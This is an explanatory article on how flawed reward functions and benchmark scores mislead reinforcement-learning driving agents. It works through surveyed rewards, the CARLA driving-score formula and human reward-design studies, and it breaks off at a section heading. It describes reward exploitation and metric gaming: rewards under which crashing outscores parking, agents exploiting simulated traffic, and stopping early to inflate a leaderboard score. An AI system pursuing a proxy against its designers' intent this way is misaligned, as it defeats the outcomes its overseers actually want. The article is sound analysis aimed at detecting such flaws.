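# Reward misdesign in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

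## How a reward function determines what a driving agent learns

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number, and adjusts its behavior to earn a higher total in the future. The reward function is the formula that produces these numbers. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train agents that drive cars, almost always in simulators, so claims about how these agents drive refer to simulated cars unless a source reports a road test. Reward misdesign means writing a reward function that gives high totals to driving its designer would reject.

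In an example drive, a car called the ego vehicle has to cover a kilometre of city street in a simulator that divides the drive into one-second time steps. The state at each step consists of the position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian, and the colour of the traffic lights. The agent observes part of this state and picks an action, such as an acceleration and a steering angle. Its policy, usually a neural network, maps observations to actions. The simulator then computes the next state, and the reward function assigns a number to what just happened. The whole drive is an episode. It ends in a terminal state, such as arrival or a crash, after which the agent can collect no more reward.

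The sum of the rewards over the drive is the return:

G = R(1) + R(2) + ... + R(T)

A learning algorithm estimates the current policy's average return from its drives, changes the policy in a direction that seems to raise that average, and repeats. Passenger comfort and damage to other cars affect what the agent learns only if the designer includes them in the reward function R.

Many algorithms instead maximise the discounted sum R(1) + γR(2) + γ²R(3) + ..., where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats discounting as an aid to training and leaves it out when calculating how a reward function scores outcomes, which is the usual view for tasks that end.

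### Three drives under an invented reward

Most published driving rewards add up several terms, and many give each term a weight:

R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + ... + wn rn

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the usual terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and point out that designers have no intuitive guide to the right balance between them. A small example shows how much depends on that balance. The weights here are invented, to keep the sums easy:

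- Progress: +0.1 for each metre gained along the route.
- Time: −0.2 for each second until the episode ends.
- Lane centre: −0.2 per second for each metre between the moving car and the middle of its lane.
- Collision: −20, once. A crash also ends the episode.

The car travels at 10 metres per second and strays half a metre from the lane centre on average, so its reward per second is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the car neither arrives nor crashes, the episode ends after 200 seconds.

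| Drive | Progress | Time | Lane centre | Collision | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed trip (100 s) | +100 | −20 | −10 | 0 | 70 |
| Crash at the halfway point (50 s) | +50 | −10 | −5 | −20 | 15 |
| Parked car (200 s) | 0 | −40 | 0 | 0 | −40 |

Almost anyone would rank the completed trip first, the parked car second and the crash last. But this reward function scores the crash 55 points above the parked car, so an agent that cannot yet finish the trip gets more reward by setting off and crashing than by staying parked.

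The obvious fix is a larger collision penalty. The crashing drive earns 35 points before the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 75 for that drive to score below the parked car. Without the time term, a penalty above 45 would be enough. The time term can also make crashing score better than waiting in the middle of a drive. Suppose a broken-down lorry permanently blocks the street and more than 100 seconds remain. Waiting then loses more points than the original 20-point crash penalty, and crashing ends the time penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this case, in which an agent hits a stationary obstacle because the accumulated penalty for waiting is larger than the collision penalty.

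A reward function that ranks the three drives correctly can still favor unsafe driving over staying parked. With a penalty of 80, the crash (−45) correctly scores just below the parked car (−40), but a policy that completes half its trips and crashes halfway through the other half averages 12.5, far above parking. If the algorithm trains with a discount factor of 0.95, the crash itself again ranks above parking, because the penalty shrinks to about 6.5 points when discounted to the start of the drive. The crashing drive is then worth 6.4 and the parked car −4.

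### True reward and shaping reward

Unlike the other terms, the lane-centre term rewards something hardly anyone cares about for its own sake. People care about arriving, how long it takes and not being hit. Terms that measure outcomes the designer wants belong to the true reward, while those that guide the agent's behaviour are shaping rewards. Designers add shaping rewards because an untrained agent hardly ever reaches its destination and so learns little from a reward for arriving. Some terms do both, such as the progress term above, which partly measures an outcome and partly guides the agent towards it.

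Hints have side effects. In the example, giving a cyclist one extra metre of room for five seconds costs the agent a point. Knox and colleagues found published rewards that paid agents for staying in the lane centre, for not changing lanes, and for steering straight, each of which is sensible on most stretches of road and wrong on some. They repeat the advice of the standard textbooks, which is to reward outcomes and leave the means to the agent. (Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, under conditions that few designers check.)

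Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lane-keeping may correlate with good driving among people who aren't rewarded for it, but the correlation can break when an algorithm searches for the policy that keeps to the lane best.

Trade-offs between outcomes in the true reward are harmless. If the true reward includes both fuel cost and collisions, correctly weighted, an agent that burns more fuel to avoid a crash is choosing correctly. A shaping term, however, can let the agent earn more reward while its driving gets worse on every outcome that matters.

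### Why driving is hard to score

Writing down the true reward is hard, even for a designer who adds no hints about how to drive. Knox and colleagues list the factors involved: progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside the car. The designer has to measure each of these and combine them into one number, with no agreed way to weigh a traffic fine against a passenger's fear.

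Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators all have a stake and would also set the reward function's trade-offs differently, and their priorities vary from one city to the next. Knox and colleagues found no published method for measuring how well a reward function matches these groups' interests. They report that designers tend to train a policy and then judge it by watching it drive.

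Delay also makes learning difficult. Much of the value of a drive is known only at its end, perhaps an hour after the decision that mattered, and the algorithm has to determine which of several thousand actions to credit. This is a large part of why designers are tempted to add hints to the reward function.

Crashes are so rare that Knox and colleagues needed a logarithmic scale running up to a million kilometres per collision to compare reward functions with human drivers. At an assumed average of 30 km/h, 1,300 hours of recorded driving covers only about 39,000 km and could easily contain no crash. For a policy that already drives fairly well, the collision term is therefore zero on nearly every step, and it gives a careful drive the same reward as one that avoided a crash by luck.

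### Three causes of bad driving

When a trained agent drives badly, the reward is one suspect among three.

A reward function is misdesigned in the strict sense when it ranks bad driving above good driving. In the table, the crash earns more reward than good driving, so a better learning algorithm would only find the crash sooner.

A reward can rank the policies correctly and still contribute to failure if it makes the better policy hard to find for the optimiser, the algorithm that searches for a high-return policy. If the collision penalty in the example is raised to 1,000, a competent policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred averages about 60, compared with −40 for the parked car. A beginner that crashes on nine trips in ten averages about −860. The beginner's quickest improvement is to stop driving, and once it has stopped, small experiments with driving lower its return. Staying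 parked is then a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves the policy, although a very different policy would score higher. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a low collision weight and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

An agent may drive badly because the reward function ranks drives wrongly or because training failed to find a drive that ranks higher. To tell which, one can compare the return of the bad drive with the return of the same drive with the fault corrected. If the bad drive has the higher return, the reward function is at fault. Knox and colleagues recommend a version of this test. They also complain that most of the papers with shaped rewards that they examined in detail did not report returns, so readers cannot tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward function or the training.

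The third possible cause is the simulator, which may differ from the place where the policy has to drive. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) present Waymax, a simulator that starts from recorded scenes of real traffic and runs each one for 80 steps, or about eight seconds. They trained agents with a very simple reward of −1 for each step in a collision and −1 for each step off the road. Some agents trained among simulated cars that brake to avoid hitting whatever is in front of them. Others trained among cars that replayed their recorded movements whatever the agent did. The agents trained among braking cars collided in 6.50% of episodes when tested among braking cars, but in 25.15% when tested in replayed traffic. The agents trained in replayed traffic collided in 8.67% of episodes when tested in replayed traffic.

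The reward was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the gap. Fu and colleagues think that the agents exploited the other cars' braking and so had little reason to learn to avoid collisions themselves. The 25.15% calls for some caution because a replayed car will drive into an ego vehicle that is merely slower than the human driver was. Both worlds are also simulations, so the experiment shows that a change in the surrounding traffic can make a policy perform worse, but not how much worse it would perform on real roads.

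In the same experiment, the highest possible return was zero, which a car could often achieve by standing still. Yet the agents drove on average between 1.6 and 2.2 times as far along the route as the human drivers had in the same scenes. The reward had no term for distance or speed, so it did not favor a human pace over a much faster one.

### Simulators and their scores

Two other simulators matter as much as Waymax. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) presents an open-source simulator of the same name for training and testing driving agents in cities, with ready-made streets, buildings and vehicles. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a data set and simulator built on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.

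Both come with scores for comparing agents, which are separate from the reward an agent trains on but have the same design problems. In nuPlan's closed-loop tests, where the car's own actions change what happens next, the score starts as a weighted average of time-to-collision and progress (weight 5 each), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2). This average is then multiplied by factors for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, failing to make progress and driving in the wrong direction. A serious at-fault crash makes the score zero, so progress cannot offset it, as it could in the weighted sum above. Failing to make progress also makes the score zero, so a car that crashes and a car that stays parked get the same score.

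CARLA's public leaderboard uses route completion and the driving score, which both recur throughout research on driving agents. Route completion is the percentage of the planned route that the car covers. The driving score is route completion multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision with a vehicle multiplied the factor by 0.6, and running a red light multiplied it by 0.7. A car that covered 80% of the route with one of each infraction scored 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6.

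This formula had a flaw that Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out. Suppose infractions come at a steady rate and multiply the penalty factor by I for every kilometre driven. After d kilometres of a route of length L, the expected score is roughly

100 × (d/L) × I^d

Route completion grows linearly with distance, while the penalty factor shrinks exponentially, so the driving score peaks at d = −1/ln(I), where I is the penalty factor per kilometre, whatever the length of the route. For one agent, I was estimated at 0.43, which puts the best stopping point at 1.18 km on routes more than ten kilometres long. Stopping that agent after about a kilometre raised its driving score on the validation routes from 0.96 to 5.10 and reduced its route completion from 68.53% to 11.47%, although it drove no better than before. The agent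 had learned by imitating another driver, without any reward function, so in this case the people entering the competition optimised the score.

CARLA replaced the formula in March 2025, acknowledging that participants had found the trick. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the penalty factor as 1 / (1 + the sum of the infraction coefficients), with a coefficient of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.4 for a red light. A single infraction lowers the score about as much as before, but ten vehicle collisions now leave a factor of 0.125, compared with 0.006 under the old formula. At a steady infraction rate, the score now always rises with distance.

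On real routes, however, infractions don't occur at a steady rate. A car with no infractions at the halfway mark has 50 points. If it then hits a pedestrian and otherwise finishes perfectly, it scores 100 × 0.5 = 50. An agent that expects to hit someone in the second half therefore gains nothing by continuing, and any further infraction makes stopping the better choice.

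## What surveys of published driving rewards found

CARLA publishes its scoring rules, so anyone can look for flaws in them. The reward functions in research papers are harder to check because many papers include only part of what determines the return. Knox and colleagues gathered 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen were all they could find in the top robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, and the other six came from respected venues more focused on autonomous driving. From the 19, they picked ten "focus papers", which they say they chose arbitrarily, and tried to reconstruct everything that affects the return in each, mostly by writing to the authors.

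Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. Readers need all of these to evaluate a published reward function. For example, a penalty of 0.1 per step subtracts 1 point per second if steps last 100 milliseconds, but 0.05 points per second if they last two seconds, and the ten papers include both step lengths. Even some first authors were unsure of these details. One didn't know how many simulated seconds a time step lasted, and the CARLA paper's first author only suspected that the discount factor was 0.99. Knox and colleagues conjecture that papers with such gaps also tend to have worse rewards, but they did not test this.

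The sample is small and consists entirely of published research. Four of the five authors worked at Bosch, a large supplier to the car industry, but their survey doesn't cover the rewards that companies keep private. Companies that test in California must report collisions and the distance driven per disengagement, which occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Those figures describe how the cars performed and don't show what reward function, if any, a company used.

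### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues examined the rewards with eight checks. In the preprint, they treat failure of any of the first four as a fault in the reward function and failure of any of the last four as a warning that calls for a closer look. The 2023 journal version counts missing attributes as a fault rather than a warning.

| Check | What counts as failing | Status |
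| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no good argument that they are harmless | Fault |
| 2. Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse gets the higher return | Fault |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate that people would not accept | Fault |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | A trained agent has a bad habit that earns it reward | Fault |
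| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no term | Warning in the preprint, fault in the journal |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Warning |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent performed well | Warning |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem specification | Warning |

Checks 2 and 3 require calculating the returns of whole drives. Of the nine rewards for which this was possible, seven scored a drive that ended in a crash above a car that stayed parked. Most of the other checks require only a careful reading of the reward and some knowledge of how its designer developed it.

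For the first check, Knox and colleagues judged with confidence that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping. Four penalised distance from the lane centre. Others rewarded overtaking or penalised hesitation at a stop sign when the car had right of way, and one penalised having the turn signal on. Two more publications were arguable cases. In one, the agent only had to stay in a lane chosen by another part of the system, so a term for distance from the lane centre came close to measuring the outcome. The other rewarded keeping to the right, which is the law in some US states. The remaining four had no shaping.

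Eight of the 13 were among the focus papers. None of the eight specified which part of its reward was the true reward and which was shaping, and none guaranteed that the shaping left the best policies unchanged. Two acknowledged using shaping, and one of those, about a racing game, discussed its harmful effects. Only three reported the returns of their trained agents. These counts cover only what the designers wrote down. Shaping can be harmless even if nobody has argued that it is, so failing this check doesn't establish that an agent drove worse because of its shaping.

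Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suggest that designers had already found and removed any such loopholes while tuning the reward. If so, a survey of papers misses many of the worst rewards, because authors publish the reward they had after tuning.

The check for missing attributes compares each reward with the survey's list of eight attributes of good driving, which range from progress to effects outside the car. The rewards in all ten focus papers lacked at least one. They most often included time, collisions and progress. A reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing intersections uses only these three: −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. An agent trained on it gains nothing by braking gently for its passengers' comfort.

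The finding that all ten rewards omitted something from the list is the weakest of the survey's results, because the list is an assumption about what a complete driving reward needs. The survey itself describes the exercise as highly subjective. One of the rewards, for example, penalised acceleration and travel time, which together arguably stand in for fuel. A prototype that crosses one simulated intersection also has little need for a term for vehicle wear. The omissions would matter much more if somebody reused such a reward to train a car for public roads.

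Redundant attributes make a reward count the same outcome more than once. If a reward penalizes both collisions and repair costs, a crash that dents the ego vehicle incurs both penalties for the same dent. Deleting the collision penalty would leave out harm to people and other property, while deleting the repair penalty would leave out wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to outside objects, and repairs to the car, so that the designer can delete the third part, which the repair penalty already covers.

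### Which terms are most common

Two later reviews cover more papers in less detail. Abouelazm and colleagues looked at how designers combined the terms of each reward, and list 13 papers that simply add the terms, nine that add them with hand-tuned weights, and five that switch between reward values depending on the situation. One paper puts the objectives in a strict order of importance.

Abouelazm and colleagues object that a plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress. That is true of the formula they print, but in most actual rewards the size of each term already acts as a weight. Isele's reward, for example, is a plain sum in which the penalty for a collision equals the penalty for 1,000 time steps. A more serious problem with both plain and weighted sums is that a balance that suits a motorway may not suit a school street. None of the papers they reviewed adjusted its reward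 to the driving context. Those with a target speed usually fixed it in advance, often at the speed limit, regardless of traffic or weather.

Twelve of the surveyed papers give every collision the same penalty, so a slow scrape is penalized as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine leave out comfort altogether. Some reward speed or distance without checking direction, so the agent can earn reward for progress while driving away from its destination. Most traffic rules that appear are simple terms, such as staying in lane, and no paper treats the speed limit as a strict limit.

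Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, cover around 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator. They list the papers that use each kind of reward term, and counting the entries gives a rough ranking:

| Reward term | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Collision | 72 |
| Keeping to a desired speed | 59 |
| Distance from the lane centre or planned path | 38 |
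| Heading in line with the road | 31 |
| Reaching the goal | 26 |
| Large or abrupt steering | 21 |
| Progress along the route | 14 |
| Traffic infractions, such as running a red light | 7 |

The count for collisions probably understates how many rewards penalize a crash. One of Knox's focus papers, by Toromanoff and colleagues, has no separate collision term but deducts a point when an episode ends, and a crash ends it. The count for infractions also understates how many rewards address traffic law, because speeding and crossing lane markings are counted separately. Even so, far more papers include a reward for keeping a desired speed than for reaching the destination.

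Delavari and colleagues classify lane position and heading as safety terms, but by the standard of Knox and colleagues, both are mostly shaping, meaning hints about how to drive. At least one of the two appears in 46 papers, so shaping is also common in this larger collection. The collection is weak evidence about whether practice has changed, because it pools papers from different years. The 2024 review is no better evidence of change, because it includes at least five of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues focused on.

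The reviews disagree about what designers should do next. Delavari and colleagues complain that rewards are often too sparse, giving the agent informative feedback too rarely, and they call for better shaping. They also criticise adding several objectives into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them, and note that experiments usually compare only a few hand-made reward variants. They describe another problem with agents that learn partly from a demonstrator. The same manoeuvre can earn a high reward when the demonstrator performs it and a low one when the agent tries it, which inflates the estimated value of the demonstrated actions and destabilises learning.

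Knox and colleagues worry more that shaping changes which policy scores best. Much of the conflict disappears if the designer keeps shaping separate from the true reward, because the shaping can then be as dense as learning requires while the true reward still measures how well the agent drives. Almost none of the surveyed work did this, so readers usually have a single formula for both guiding learning and measuring driving.

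Abouelazm and colleagues found no general framework for validating a driving reward other than the eight checks, which they consider impractical to apply by hand in such a complex domain. Nobody can inspect every situation in which a reward might encourage bad driving. They propose starting from existing programs that automatically generate dangerous traffic scenes. Much of this objection does not apply to checks 2 and 3, which require the returns of only two or three simple drives.

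### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Knox and colleagues corresponded with the researchers who designed the rewards in eight focus papers, and all of them had used trial and error. They wrote down a sum of terms, trained an agent, watched what it did, changed the weights or the terms, and repeated this until the agent drove acceptably.

Tuning a reward by trial and error can overfit it, so that it works in the setting where the designer tuned it and poorly elsewhere. If a designer tests each version with one algorithm and a short training run, a low collision penalty may look best because it gets an untrained agent moving sooner. The penalty may then be too low if the designer trains the final agent for much longer, because a competent agent could gain more reward by taking risks. Another algorithm that explores more might never have needed the low penalty, and a comparison under this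 reward would put it at a disadvantage. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train longer once they have settled on a reward, but they have no data on this.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" accepts trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune shaping rewards that are kept separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the method for solving the problem, not part of the problem itself. A designer may also revise the true reward after watching an agent and realising that the reward omits something people care about.

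Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested the overfitting claim not on driving but on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

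The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions, ten times each, and ranked the functions by the true score the agents accumulated during training. They then changed one setting and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rate, which controls how much each experience changes the agent's estimates, gave 0.11. They also compared four learning algorithms in pairs on a set of 107 reward functions, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

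Chance explains some of this, because training runs vary and noise pushes correlations towards zero. In one extreme case, the same reward function averaged 232,055 points with one algorithm and 107 with another. In thirty further runs, the averages were roughly 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large gap. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best. With a factor of 0.5, for example, a meal nine steps away is worth about 0.2% of an immediate one. Comparisons between algorithms are therefore cleaner evidence of overfitting than comparisons between discount factors. Booth and colleagues did not vary the length of training in these comparisons, so overfitting to the length of training remains a conjecture.

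The researchers also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, design rewards for the same task. Participants had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and each of the ten best results earned a $10 bonus. All the available algorithms could learn directly from the true score, yet 97% of participants added shaping. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average.

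Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by the study's definition. Each had discarded a reward that beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 points with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is easy to meet, because 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes amounts to four extra steps without hunger out of every 200, and because the comparison ignores the algorithm the participant had chosen. The 68% is therefore better read as a sign that overfitting is common than as an estimate of its rate.

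The session's other result doesn't depend on a threshold of this kind. Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid, usually when food and water were in opposite corners. Most participants (83%) had set the four numbers by asking how good each situation was, without working out what the rewards would add up to over time. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 to being both, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, since that seemed better than being thirsty. Under that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 a step. Only 30% of participants said anything showing they had considered how reward accumulates.

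## What published rewards pay for a crash and for progress

Working out how most published driving rewards accumulate takes a few lines of arithmetic and no training. For nine of their ten focus papers, Knox and colleagues estimated the returns of the same three drives as in the invented example: a completed trip, a crash halfway and a parked car. They could not do this for the tenth, by Huegle and colleagues, where a collision appears to be impossible.

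### A crash compared with a parked car

The first test checks whether a reward gives the parked car a higher return than the crash, and seven of the nine rewards fail it. Knox and colleagues presume that anyone with a stake in the drive would rather leave the car parked than have it certainly crash.

The nine papers appeared between 2017 and 2020, from groups led by Cai, Chen, Dosovitskiy, Isele, Jaritz, Liang, Min, Toromanoff and Wang. Dosovitskiy's paper introduced CARLA. Points in different rows of the table are not comparable, because each designer chose their own scale.

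| First author | Route | Crash halfway | Parked car | Completed trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cai | 40 m | −2,341.9 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Isele | 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Chen | 125 m | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Dosovitskiy | 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Jaritz | 9.87 km | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Liang | 1 km | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Min | 1 km | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Toromanoff | 1 km | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
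| Wang | 1 km | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |

Only Cai's and Isele's rewards put the parked car above the crash. (The first figure in Cai's row corrects a misprint, explained below.)

The CARLA reward is a clear example of a failure. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add up five terms at each step:

R = 1000 × (km gained towards the goal) + 0.05 × (change in speed in km/h) − 0.00002 × (change in collision damage) − 2 × (change in overlap with the pavement) − 2 × (change in overlap with the opposite lane)

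A car that drives 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h and crashes after veering fully out of its lane gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for the crash. Its return is about 501, compared with 0 for a parked car.

The 0.00002 figure depends on the assumption that damage runs from 0 to 1, which is probably wrong. CARLA's *Measurements* documentation defines the collision reading as an accumulated impulse, in kilogram-metres per second. A 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 60 km/h and stops dead would register about 25,000, for a deduction of half a point. That deduction is uncertain for the 2017 paper, because CARLA switched to standard units only in version 0.8.0 (CARLA, 2018). If the older version measured length in centimetres, as its underlying game engine does, the deduction for the same crash would be 50 points. The crashing drive would then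 score about 451, still far above parking.

The two overlap terms respond to changes in overlap, so a car loses 2 points when it mounts the pavement and gets them back when it returns to the road. Without discounting, the net penalty for a detour along the pavement is zero, however long it lasts.

In traffic, in the town where it had trained, the agent hit a stationary object every 0.42 km on average and another car every 0.58 km, which is roughly one collision every 240 metres. Under this reward, driving 240 metres and then crashing scores much higher than staying put. But a completed trip scores about twice as much as a crash halfway, and the agent completed only 7% of its trips in those conditions. It missed a great deal of the reward that good driving would have earned, so the reward doesn't fully explain its poor driving, and training failed too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues blame limited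 tuning and the difficulty of the task, among other things.

They also noticed that the agent rarely hit pedestrians, about once every 17.8 km, and suggested that a large negative reward for these collisions could be why. But the formula doesn't appear to include such a penalty, since it has a single term for all collisions. A pedestrian is much lighter than a car, so hitting one would normally produce a smaller impulse and a smaller deduction. The simulated pedestrians try to avoid vehicles, which may have helped keep collisions rare.

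Chen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to drive through a roundabout in CARLA. Their reward for speed peaks at 5 points per step when the car travels at 5 metres per second, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. A time penalty of 0.1 reduces this to 4.9 points per step. A collision subtracts 10 points, which the car offsets in about two steps, or one metre of driving. The drive that crashes after 62.5 metres lasts 125 steps and collects 612.5 points, then loses 10 for the collision and 1 for leaving the lane. The parked car loses 50 points to the time penalty. For the crash to score below the parked car, the collision penalty would have to exceed 661.5 points.

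Other rewards in the table also let a short period of driving offset the penalty for a crash. With Toromanoff's reward, a single 0.1-second step at the desired speed offsets the one-point crash penalty. With Min's, it takes about a third of a second at 80 km/h, if the simulator ran at 30 steps per second. With Wang's, it takes nearly seven seconds, and most of the reward in that time comes from a bonus of up to 7.5 points a second for keeping away from other vehicles. Wang's reward also gives the same 50-point penalty for running out of time as for a collision.

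Under all nine rewards, a completed trip still scores higher than a crash, so the wrong ranking matters mainly for agents that fail often, as nearly all do early in training.

### How many crashes a reward allows

Ranking the parked car above the crash is a weak test of a reward. With a collision penalty of 80, the invented reward passed this test but still ranked a policy that crashes often above one that never drives.

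The second test therefore finds the crash rate at which driving and parking score equally, called the indifference point. It rests on an axiom of utility theory: if one outcome is worse than a second and the second is worse than a third, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the one in the middle. Here the gamble is to drive, with probability p of completing the trip and 1 − p of crashing halfway:

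G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

At this point there are p/(1 − p) completed trips for every crash. Each completed trip covers the whole route and the crashing trip covers half of it, so

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

A higher result means a stricter reward. Isele's intersection reward has three terms, for time, collisions and success. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and covers six lane widths, about 20 metres. The episode ends after 20 seconds, or 100 steps.

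- Completed crossing: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- Crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- Parked car: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

Driving and parking therefore have the same expected return when the probability of completing a crossing is p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.8349, and driving has the higher return above that. At this probability, a policy completes about 5.06 crossings per crash. If the crash counts as half a crossing, that is (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 km = 0.11 km per collision, which matches the published figure.

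Cai and colleagues (2019) trained LeTS-Drive, a system for driving slowly through crowds, with a stricter reward. It deducts 0.1 for each 0.1-second step, another 0.1 for each step with acceleration or braking, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second. The article by Knox and colleagues gives the crashing drive a return of −515.71, which leaves out the v² term. At LeTS-Drive's average speed of 1.35 metres per second, the full formula gives −2,341.86. The error affects only the printed return, because the article's other results, p = 0.9617 and 1.02 km per collision, follow from the correct value. Using −515.71 would have given 0.2 km per collision.

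This is the strictest of the nine rewards. For comparison, Knox and colleagues took police-reported crash rates for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most crashes per kilometre, and multiplied them by 37 to account for an illegal level of alcohol. They report that the LeTS-Drive reward would favour driving by a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as this hypothetical drunk teenager. That puts the teenager at roughly 2,000 km per collision, which none of the nine rewards comes close to requiring.

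To make Isele's reward that strict, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000, because a 20-metre route means 100,000 successful crossings for every crash. A penalty that large may teach an untrained agent never to move. Later experiments address this objection.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, although nearly all the agents were trained with it. For Isele's reward, applying the paper's discount factor of 0.99 at every step raises the result from 0.11 to about 0.14 km per collision. LeTS-Drive used no discounting, so its figure stays the same.

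In other cases, leaving out discounting hides a fault. Liang and colleagues (2018) deduct 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 100 for every 0.1-second step in which the car overlaps the opposite lane. At 60 km/h the car earns 60 points a step. Without discounting, swerving into an empty opposite lane clearly scores higher than hitting a pedestrian, because a collision ends the episode and the car loses thousands of points it could have earned later. But they trained with a discount factor of 0.9, which limits the value of all future driving to at most 600 points. With that discounting, a swerve that takes more than about 1.1 seconds scores lower than hitting the pedestrian.

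The parked car's return is another weak point because it depends on a time limit that designers mostly set for convenience. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the agent's view was blocked. With that limit, the parked car loses 3 points instead of 1, and the result falls to 0.05 km per collision. Declining the trip could instead score 0, as Knox and colleagues assume for Min's motorway task, where stopping would be dangerous. Isele's result then rises to 0.26 km per collision. The same change reverses the conclusion for LeTS-Drive. Its reward terms are all deductions, and even a completed trip scores −31.42, so a car that could score 0 by declining would never drive, however safe it was.

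Route lengths matter less. Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km trip where a paper gave too little information. Trips in CARLA's hardest task averaged 770 metres in the training town, and driving half that distance still earns the CARLA agent 385 points. In Isele's case, doubling the route length would double the kilometres per collision if the returns stayed the same. Knox and colleagues also assumed nearly faultless driving before the crash, which raises the crash's return and makes the first test harder to pass. In most of the seven failures, the margin is too wide for this assumption to change the ranking.

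Each calculation also covers only one kind of crash. LeTS-Drive's penalty grows with the square of speed, so at 5 metres per second, with everything else unchanged, the reward would allow one collision about every 11 km. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator counts a slight scrape as a collision. They also average over all roads, although intersections are more dangerous per kilometre than motorways. These differences make the comparison with human drivers rough, but they would have to account for a factor of 2,000 for even the strictest reward to match the drunk teenager's crash rate.

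The reward from Jaritz and colleagues shouldn't count among the nine rewards, because they trained their agent for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues warn against judging it by road standards. Without this reward, six of the remaining eight fail the first test, and the second result is unchanged.

A crash can also be compared with a delay, which leaves the parked car out of the calculation. Isele's reward subtracts 0.05 points for each second of waiting. Crashing instead of getting across lowers the return by 11 points, which is the 10-point penalty plus the lost point for success. Waiting one more second for a safer gap therefore raises the return only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 0.05/11, or about 1 in 220. If the wait lowers the chance by 1 in 500, the agent gets a higher return by going now. For LeTS-Drive at its average speed, the threshold is about 1 in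 2,300.

### Paying for half a trip

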